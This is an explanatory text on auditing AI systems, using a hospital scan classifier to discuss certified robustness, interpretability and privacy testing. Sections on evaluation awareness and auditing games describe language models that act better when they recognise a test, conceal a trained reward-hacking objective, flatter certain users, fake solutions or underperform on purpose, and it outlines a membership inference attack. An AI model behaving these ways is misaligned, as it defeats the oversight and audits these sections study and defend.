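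### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the system's answer. Exact methods analyse the network itself to find this bound, but by 2019 nobody had scaled them beyond moderate-sized networks. Cohen and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which doesn't require analysing the network. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of a scan, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee covers only this smoothed classifier, so a hospital that wanted the guarantee would have to use the smoothed version on its patients.

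The size of the guarantee is a radius:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The noise added to each pixel has standard deviation σ. On a noisy copy, the original classifier gives its most common answer with probability *p*₁ and the runner-up with probability *p*₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same if the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes is below *R*.

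With only two possible answers, "urgent" and "routine", *p*₂ is 1 − *p*₁ and the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁). An attacker who shifts the scan by a distance *d* also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The proof considers the worst case, in which the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to the shift. The probability of the original answer then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half, enough to win the vote, until *d* reaches σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁). Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

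Suppose black is 0 and white is 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier calls 99% of the noisy copies urgent. Then *R* is about 1.16, which covers an attacker who turns one black pixel white. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over a scan of a million pixels, each pixel can change by only about a third of one step on a scale of 256 greys. The random noise has a total length of about 500, more than 400 times the radius. Tolerating a lot of random noise therefore protects against only a small amount of well-aimed change. This comparison slightly understates the protection the method can give, because larger images stay legible under stronger noise, and a larger σ gives a larger radius.

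The guarantee also has practical limits. Nobody can compute *p*₁ exactly, so the auditor estimates a lower bound by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures. Everyday predictions need far fewer copies. With 100, each took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force it to decline by pushing the vote towards a tie. In the hospital, these refusals would be tolerable if every undecided scan went straight to a radiologist.

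A more serious limitation is that the certificate proves robustness only within the radius *R*, which measures only one kind of closeness. A radiologist would hardly notice a scan tilted by a few degrees, but the tilt changes many pixels and can easily exceed *R*. A new scanner's contrast settings can do the same.

### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best smoothed classifiers gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% because the larger radius needs more noise. Those scores are out of date, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still ranked smoothing as the strongest certification method, with slow prediction and certification as its main weakness. The same paper treats it as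 well known that a tiny, well-chosen change can alter the output of virtually any undefended model.

In 2025, Cresswell still described adversarial training as the main way to improve robustness to attack, with the same loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. By late 2026, buyers still could not look up a single score for the robustness of image classifiers. Owotogbe and colleagues find that evaluations differ in their attacks, severity of changes, datasets, metrics and pass thresholds, which makes results hard to compare. Developers can make a classifier considerably more robust, but doing so lowers its accuracy or takes more computing time. A hospital would have to test its own product under its own conditions.

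### How many tests are enough

Cohen and colleagues face a problem common to all audits of rare failures. Even if the classifier gives the same answer on all *n* noisy copies, they cannot conclude that *p*₁ is 1. They can conclude only that *p*₁ is at least α^(1/*n*), with a chance α of being wrong.

Setting α to 0.05 in the same bound gives the rule applied to the classifier's track record. After *n* independent urgent scans without a miss, the true miss rate is, with 95% confidence, at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. If the hospital sees 20 urgent cases a day, it needs just over four years to collect the 30,000 scans required to rule out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000.

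After a single miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would need about 47,000 scans, or about 63,000 after two misses. With no misses, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the number of scans needed to 46,000.

Good classifiers can also fail this test. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 scans without a miss. Even one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would miss at least one scan in about a quarter of such audits. An auditor who wants to pass good products reliably has to plan for more tests and allow a few misses.

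The tests must be independent. An auditor short of data might take 300 urgent scans and make 100 noisy versions of each. That gives 30,000 images but only 300 patients, and if none of them has a particular rare disease, the test will not show whether the classifier can recognise it. The set provides little more evidence about new patients than 300 tests would, and 300 tests can rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 100. The scans must also be a random sample of those the classifier will be used on. If the software company chose them, the conclusion applies only to scans that the company would choose.

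### When conditions drift

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the population that supplied the test scans. Suppose the classifier passes with 30,000 scans, then the hospital installs a new scanner that produces a tenth of its images. If the classifier misses 1% of the urgent cases on those images, the overall miss rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the audit supported. The audit contained no error, but it had no images from the new scanner, so its 30,000 successes were not evidence about them.

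Scanners are only one source of drift. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people change how they behave in response to a system's outputs, and that new uses appear after deployment. Doctors who find the classifier helpful might start sending it children's scans, although the software company trained it on adults' scans.

One proposal is to treat an audit as continuous statistical monitoring, which estimates the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit and updates the estimate as data arrive. This suits the problem better than a single test before deployment, but it is slow to detect rare failures. In the example, the new scanner produces two urgent scans a day, so at a miss rate of 1% the classifier misses one every 50 days on average, and several months could pass before anyone saw a pattern. Monitoring the inputs is faster, because a change in average brightness or contrast shows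 up within days and can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Such a change is a reason to test again, though it does not show that the classifier has become worse.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. A hospital that checks its AI system weekly and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time should expect two or three a year even if nothing has changed. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slow to investigate a real problem.

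### What a robustness audit should include

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act does not specify how to audit robustness, and their October 2026 study tries to establish what a robustness audit method should include.

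They searched for research published between January 2019 and February 2026, found 2,890 records and kept 74 studies. From these they derived 43 requirements, which 128 practitioners then rated. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. They added a 44th requirement, on models, data and services from outside suppliers, based on the practitioners' comments. An auditor who cannot examine such a component must state how that limits the conclusion. This would matter to the hospital if the software company had built its classifier on a network that someone else trained.

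Under the scope requirements, an audit should state the claim, the system's boundary, the setting in which people will use the system, the kinds of disturbance and failure the audit covers, its assumptions, and its exclusions with reasons for them. The explained exclusions are probably the most useful item. If a report says it excludes deliberate attacks because the scanners sit on a closed network, readers can dispute that reason instead of having to guess whether the audit considered attacks at all.

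The auditor should identify which other properties a robustness measure might affect, including accuracy, fairness, privacy, explainability and cost, and compare them before and after applying it. Suppose adversarial training cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 40% but raises the miss rate on ordinary scans from 2% to 4%. In a hospital that sees thousands of ordinary urgent scans a year and has never seen an attack, this change would do more harm than good, but it would look like an improvement in a report that gave only the attack success rates.

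The requirements call for new assessments at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, a new deployment, a robustness failure or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Each assessment should establish which earlier conclusions the change affects. Some practitioners warned against repeating the work after every minor update. That is reasonable, but someone has to decide which updates are minor, and the developer has an interest in that decision.

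The 81% agreement in the survey is weaker support for the list than it appears. The researchers invited 1,720 people, received 143 responses and discarded 15. Of the remaining 128 respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had taken part in such work. Items such as defining an audit's scope are also easy to agree with. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the list in real audits, so it is unknown whether it would help auditors find more faults or agree with one another more often. For now, the list is best used to check an audit report for omissions.

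### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in use as it does under test. A scan classifier processes a test scan and a patient's scan the same way unless someone builds in a difference, as Volkswagen did with software that lowered its cars' emissions during tests. A language model can detect from the wording of a request that it is probably being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than it otherwise would.

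References to possibly being in a test appeared much more often in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than in that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the publication Transformer. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, therefore concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals and conduct match what its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI asks readers to interpret that absence alongside the failures that remain, the findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated, and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

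The 3/*n* calculation shows how much evidence an audit can lose this way. Suppose the hospital wants a language model to draft letters to patients, and an auditor runs 30,000 tests without finding a harmful letter. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved more safely in those than it otherwise would, only the other 3,000 are informative about ordinary use. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and if the model recognised every test, the audit provides no upper bound.

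A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. An auditor can look for a difference by comparing the tests in which the model mentions an evaluation with those in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so it may recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows. More tests of the same kind do not help, because the model can recognise those too. The hospital's auditor would do better to mix the tests with real requests from the letter-writing system, with patients' details removed. The strongest evidence would still come from checking a random sample of the letters the model drafts once it is in use, before anyone sends them.

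## Auditing interpretability

A test can show how often the chest-scan classifier misses an urgent case without showing what in the image it responds to. Finding that out requires interpretability, which has two roles in auditing that people often confuse. It can be something radiologists and patients are entitled to, or a tool that helps auditors find faults the tests missed.

Clinicians and regulators increasingly demand that AI decisions be explainable, according to the 2025 review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*. One reason Cresswell gives is that a person who has to accept or reject an output can compare the reasoning behind it with their own expertise. An auditor can test whether explanations help with this by showing radiologists a mixture of correct and incorrect AI flags, half of them with explanations, and comparing how often they overrule the incorrect ones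 with and without explanations. The explanations fail this test if they only make radiologists accept more flags, both correct and incorrect, even if the radiologists find them clear.

Unlike an explanation for users, an auditor's tool should be judged only by whether it finds faults. It may need the classifier's weights and a week of a specialist's time, and its results may mean nothing to a radiologist. A classifier can therefore come with coloured overlays that doctors like but auditors find useless, and auditors can learn a lot about a classifier that gives its users no explanation. An auditor who writes "interpretability: satisfactory" should state whether they examined the explanations for users or the tools for auditing.

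### Readable models and added explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. A sepsis score, for example, might give two points for a fever and three for low blood pressure, and a doctor can check the sum by hand. Computer scientists call such scores and small decision trees inherently interpretable. Deep neural networks are not, so someone has to construct an explanation afterwards, usually for one output at a time. For images, the standard explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the output.

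Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published a widely used method in 2016 called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates the complicated model near one input with a simple one. For a chest scan that the classifier has flagged as urgent, it works like this:

1. The program divides the scan into patches, perhaps 50 of them.
2. It makes many copies of the scan and greys out a random selection of patches in each. A list *z* of ones and zeros records which patches remain visible.
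3. It runs the classifier on every copy and notes the probability of "urgent", *f*(*z*).
4. It gives each copy a weight, π(*z*), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model, *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …, choosing the numbers *w* that make the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible while using only a few patches.
6. It reports the patches with the largest *w* as the explanation.

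Suppose only two patches matter, the edge of a collapsed lung and the label that the bedside scanner prints. The classifier gives 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with the lung edge hidden, 0.4 with the label hidden and 0.3 with both hidden. The linear model fits these numbers exactly, with a weight of 0.1 for the lung edge and 0.5 for the label. With only black-box access, the auditor has found that the classifier relies mostly on the label.

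The method works less well when patches interact. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 if either patch is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. If all four copies count equally, LIME gives each patch a weight of 0.4, and the linear model then predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the original scan. If only copies with at most one hidden patch count, both weights are zero and neither patch seems to matter. The explanation therefore depends on how LIME defines "near", even though the classifier is the same.

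### Shortcuts in medical images

The printed label is an invented example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found real shortcuts in neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so a network could score well by recognising the collection. The networks did well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps and artificially altered images pointed to irrelevant cues, including the markers that radiographers place at the edge of an X-ray to show left and right.

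An ordinary test would have missed this fault because the test images contained the same shortcut as the training images. A shift test on another hospital's images would have revealed the drop in performance but not the reason for it. The developer needs the reason to know what to fix, and the hospital needs it to know which future changes to worry about.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that try to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published their study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

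The researchers used counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to differ for the classifier to change its output. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to turn a photograph into two realistic variants, one the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. They trained the model to change only features that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of these pairs without knowing which variant was which. They noted which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.

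All five classifiers relied heavily on how dark the growth was, and nearly always in the way a dermatologist would. The exception was a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs but tested on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. The classifiers also responded to features that no guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes. In dermatoscope images, hair on the surrounding skin usually made them more likely to classify a growth as benign. One app, Scanoma, was more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. Darker surrounding skin also made classifiers more likely to predict malignancy, most noticeably in one trained only on pictures of light skin. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was skin tone or lighting, and considered both worrying.

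Several classifiers also seemed to respond to a pink tint across the whole image. To test this, the team digitally shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to output "benign" and another, Scanoma, more likely to output "malignant", as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. A different camera or lamp could therefore change a diagnosis. A saliency map would probably not have revealed this, because it highlights particular regions and a tint affects the whole image.

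Scanoma's choice of which image in a pair looked malignant matched the dermatologists' more often than any other classifier's did, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. A classifier that appears to reason like a doctor can therefore be less accurate than one that doesn't.

Dermatologists can describe only what they notice, so the method could miss a pattern that a classifier relies on but no human would pick out. It is also likely to miss features that seldom appear in the images. The audit covered only classifiers that the team could obtain or rebuild, which excluded other prominent ones whose developers declined to share their weights.

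### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Auditors of language models have less information to start from, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a chatbot might misbehave. In an auditing game, one group of researchers deliberately gives a model a fault, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran such a game with a model they had trained towards reward hacking, which means aiming for whatever scores well in training, whether or not people want it. They had also trained the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

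People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents replay it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If attempts were independent, just four would give a 43% chance of at least one success. The modest gain from pooling suggests that the agents tended to fail in similar ways, or that the right answer was hard to tell from the wrong ones. The tools for interpretability and for searching the training data mattered most.

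The auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier interpretability tools had helped by leading the auditor to the training data behind this behaviour. Without that data, auditors won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Success therefore depended heavily on whether the developer let the auditor see the data.

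A natural language autoencoder is meant to make auditors less dependent on the training data. It uses two modified copies of the language model. One describes the model's activations in plain English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With this tool, auditors found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. That is at least four times the earlier rate, but they still failed in about six of every seven attempts.

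The same tool can help detect when a model recognises a test but does not mention it. In a test of whether Claude, Anthropic's model, would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions contained signs that it had recognised an evaluation 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned one in its written output. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use them. An auditor with only black-box access would not have seen these signs.

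Deeper access does not always lead to better audits, however. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and counted an attempt as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and between 52% and 58% of the time with the best tools, none of which examined the model's internals. These tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts that, for instance, supplied the first words of the model's answer or had it write the user's next message.

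One of the 56 models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent used that clue to identify the behavior in 14 of 16 attempts, and in 15 of 16 for a version the researchers had trained differently.

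White-box tools helped with some models and made results worse with others. One tool altered activations to make the models more honest, but it often led them to confess to faults they did not have. The agent wasted time on these, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, a tool correctly pointed to features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model faked solutions to impossible problems. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but the investigator does not reach the right conclusion.

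These results weaken the general argument for white-box access, but perhaps not by much. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best, and the researchers expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. The same paper cites a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who finds nothing in such a model has learned very little, whatever access the developer gave.

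### Explanations that mislead

A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because it gives an auditor a reason to stop looking. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple check for saliency maps. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A saliency map that reflects what the classifier learned should then change drastically. Some methods' maps did, but others hardly changed. In a second check, they trained a classifier on images with shuffled labels, and some methods' maps still looked much like those from a classifier trained on the correct labels.

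The maps that failed were convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a program can do without a classifier. Hospital staff could see the lung outlined in such a map and conclude that the classifier was examining the lung. The check takes little effort, and an auditor with white-box access should run it on any saliency method before relying on the results. Passing it shows that a map depends on the classifier, but the map may still be wrong.

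Developers can also deceive an explanation method. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues did this to LIME, whose altered copies look unlike real data. They built a system that applied a biased rule to real cases but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked like one of those copies. LIME's explanations then listed harmless features. A software company could do the same with the chest-scan classifier, because a scan full of grey patches is easy to recognise. The trick resembles Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends them to, and Cresswell notes that they are often less faithful for some groups than for others.

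Later methods fix some of these problems. Realistic counterfactual images are harder for a cheating developer to distinguish from real ones than greyed-out copies are. DeGrave and colleagues also compared two generated images with each other, rather than one with the original, so that nobody would mistake a flaw of the generative model for something the classifier relied on. Their colour experiment went further and tested the explanation by changing the colour directly. They could do this only for colour because no existing technique could reliably add or remove most other features, such as an irregular pattern of pigment, without changing the rest of the image.

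Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check, because a description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can still be wrong. One stated that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false description of the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions, and try to confirm them by other methods.

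### What the tools could do by late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

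One reason for the change is that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more, so the need for tools that read activations is more urgent. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

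Anthropic already bases some monitors for deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Auditors should not rely primarily on them either. As with attacks on a classifier, a fault that the auditor can reproduce is real, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system has none.

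### Whether an opaque system can pass

The hospital may still have a classifier that does well in every test but that nobody can explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not use such models for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one would do. She pointed out that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the model everywhere, because people could then use the explanation and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a doctor cannot know which. Rudin also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age, temperature and blood pressure.

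That is a strong argument against an opaque sepsis model, whose inputs are mostly of this kind. It is weaker for chest scans, because a single pixel means nothing and no short formula can turn a million of them into a diagnosis. Rudin responded by building networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of earlier ones, so that a doctor can see which resemblance led to the result. But the doctor may still not know in what respect the network rates two parts as similar.

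The ethicist Alex John London defended opaque systems in medicine in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. Medicine has also often gone wrong by trusting a plausible mechanism over results. On this view, the hospital should ask for careful proof that the classifier is accurate at its intended task, and more patients would die if the hospital rejected the more accurate system because nobody could explain it.

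The disagreement is largely about how well test results apply to new conditions. Aspirin works in much the same way in patients in Leeds and Lyon because the relevant chemistry is the same, but a classifier that relies on a printed label stops working when the label changes. The 2026 review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that unexplained diagnoses may rest on an incidental feature, and that nobody can be sure how a network will behave with images from a new device. London's argument therefore holds only if the tests cover the conditions of use, including ones in which likely shortcuts would fail.

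An opaque classifier can reasonably pass on those terms, provided that the audit report limits its conclusion to the scanners and patients in the tests. The case for passing it is stronger if radiologists read every scan within a safe time, since they can judge the image without knowing why the classifier flagged it. A system that chose treatments by itself would need more, because a doctor could not check its choice by looking at the same image. The hospital also has to repeat the tests each time it replaces a scanner, whereas engineers who knew what the classifier relied on could first check whether the new scanner changes any of it.

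## Auditing privacy

A privacy audit of the chest-scan classifier has to establish whether the software company obtained its training scans lawfully, whether it stores them securely, and whether the classifier itself reveals anything about the patients in them. A company can meet one of these requirements and fail another. It might have every patient's consent but keep the scans on an unprotected server, or it might obtain and store the scans properly but sell a classifier that reveals information about patients.

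Lawfulness and security matter for any database. Auditors check lawfulness through contracts, consent forms and records of where the data came from. They check security by finding out who can reach the data and by trying to break in. Leakage from the model is specific to machine learning. Engineers can write a conventional program without putting any patient's data in it, but a network's weights can keep traces of its training records. Even if the company deletes every scan after training, it could still ship those traces to each hospital that buys the product.

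The European Data Protection Board brings together the privacy regulators of the European Union's member states. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce that data.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a given person's record was in the training data. A successful attack on the chest-scan classifier would reveal that someone had been a patient at this hospital, and one on a model trained only on people with HIV would reveal a diagnosis. The attacker usually needs to have the record already, so the likely attackers are parties such as an insurer that holds a copy of the scan.

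The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples better than other examples, so their loss on them is lower. A low loss proves little by itself, since some scans are easy for any classifier. The strongest attacks therefore use reference models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describe one of the best, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA. Against the hospital's classifier it would go like this:

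1. The attacker collects scans similar to the company's, adds the target patient's scan, and trains perhaps 100 reference classifiers, each on a random half of the collection.
2. The attacker runs the target scan through every reference classifier and records the loss. About half of these classifiers trained on the scan and half did not, which gives two groups of losses.
3. The attacker runs the scan through the company's classifier and calculates how much better its loss fits the first group than the second.
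4. If that ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the scan was in the training data.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly names. Suppose an insurer holds scans of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. With a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, the attack names 100 members and 990 other people, so its precision, the share of named people who are members, is only about 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that earlier work overstated LiRA's success partly by ignoring how small the share of members can be. LiRA's precision also fell when developers had taken standard steps to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

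As with adversarial examples, a failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe, as Cresswell points out. The auditor may have trained too few reference models or used scans that differ too much from the company's. An attack that does no better than chance on average across 10,000 patients may also still identify the one with a very rare tumour, since the classifier had no similar scans to learn from and may have memorised that patient's scan.

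### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit that holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, *D* a set of training data, and *D*′ the same set with one person's record added or removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

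Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Suppose an attacker would have a 1% chance of naming a certain patient as a member if the company had left her scan out. Ignoring δ, including her scan can raise this probability to at most 1.1% with an ε of 0.1, and to at most 2.7% with an ε of 1. With an ε of 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the limit is above 100% and gives her no protection in this case.

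The term δ allows for rare failures, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. With δ at 1 in 10,000, a procedure could publish the full record of one patient chosen at random from 10,000 and still satisfy the inequality, even with ε at zero.

Later processing of the results cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee. But the guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished classifier. An auditor also has to ask what the company counted as one record. If it counted each scan separately, a patient with five scans has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

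The standard way to train a network under this limit is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In each step, the program:

1. picks a random batch *B* of records;
2. computes the gradient *g* for each record separately, which shows how the weights would have to change to fit that record better;
3. clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to length *C*;
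4. adds up the clipped gradients, together with random noise in proportion to *C*;
5. divides the total by the batch size and moves the weights a small step accordingly.

In symbols, the weights θ change as follows:

θ_new = θ − (λ/|*B*|) × (Σ clip(*g*) + σ*C*ξ), where clip(*g*) = *g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖)

Here λ sets the step size, σ sets the amount of noise, and ξ is a fresh draw from the bell curve for each weight. If *C* is 1, clipping shrinks an unusual scan's gradient from length 20 to length 1. This limits how much any one scan can contribute, and the noise hides contributions of that size. Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy, often more for under-represented groups.

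Each training step reduces privacy. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives an approximation in which the privacy loss grows with the number of steps and the square of each record's chance of selection, and shrinks as the square of σ grows.

### Testing a claimed epsilon

Suppose the software company says it trained the classifier with an ε of 1. A mathematical proof supports that figure only if the code does what the proof assumes. A programmer might have clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of clipping each scan's gradient separately. The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an auditor can test it by using attacks to find a lower limit. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, there is an error in the proof, the code or the audit.

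The lower limit follows from the definition. Let *D* include the target scan and *D*′ leave it out, and let *S* be all the results that lead the attacker to guess "member". The probability on the left of the inequality is then the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranged, this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If the attack on the hospital's classifier has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is close to zero, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. This contradicts the company's claim that ε is 1, which would limit an attack with an FPR of 1% to a TPR of about 2.7%. The result is consistent with a claim of 4 but doesn't confirm it, because a better attack might show that ε is at least 5.

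The figure of 2.3 depends on knowing the two rates exactly, but an auditor has to estimate them. The direct method is to train the classifier many times with the target scan and many times without it, and count how often the attack guesses "member". *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes using Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give a cautious range for a proportion, to turn these counts into a valid lower limit on ε. Suppose the attack guesses "member" in 100 of 1,000 runs with the scan and in 10 of 1,000 without it. The true TPR could then be as low as 8.2% and the true FPR as high as 1.8%, so the lower limit on ε drops to 1.5. With the same proportions but only 100 runs of each kind, the two ranges overlap and the audit can't establish a lower limit above zero.

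If one training run took a day, the 2,000 runs would keep a machine busy for more than five years.

### Auditing with one training run

Steinke and colleagues get the necessary repetition from a single training run by testing many records at once. The auditor prepares a set of test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

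If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for an ε of 1. An auditor who got 800 of 1,000 guesses right could conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.2. People had already tried attacking many records at once, but they had no proof that the results were valid evidence when all the records affect the same model. Steinke and colleagues supplied the proof. Their test on a network that classifies small photographs gave a lower limit of 1.8 for ε, compared with a theoretical upper limit of 4.

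Such a gap could mean that the theory is too pessimistic or that the audit is too weak. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that a one-run audit can miss real leaks however cleverly the auditor chooses the canaries. A procedure that publishes one random patient's record exposes that patient completely, but the auditor also has to guess about many other patients, and the output reveals nothing about them. A procedure that leaks everything once in 1,000 runs will probably look safe in a single run. The canaries also interfere with one another, because their effects mix in the same weights. The definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every record but one, whereas the auditor does not know which of the other canaries were in the training data.

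Later methods have narrowed the gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised the lower limit by up to three times by using a stronger attack. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use each canary's score directly instead of reducing it to a guess of "in" or "out". For a network trained with an ε of 8, they found a lower limit of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. However, their method requires access to the noisy gradients at every training step and assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

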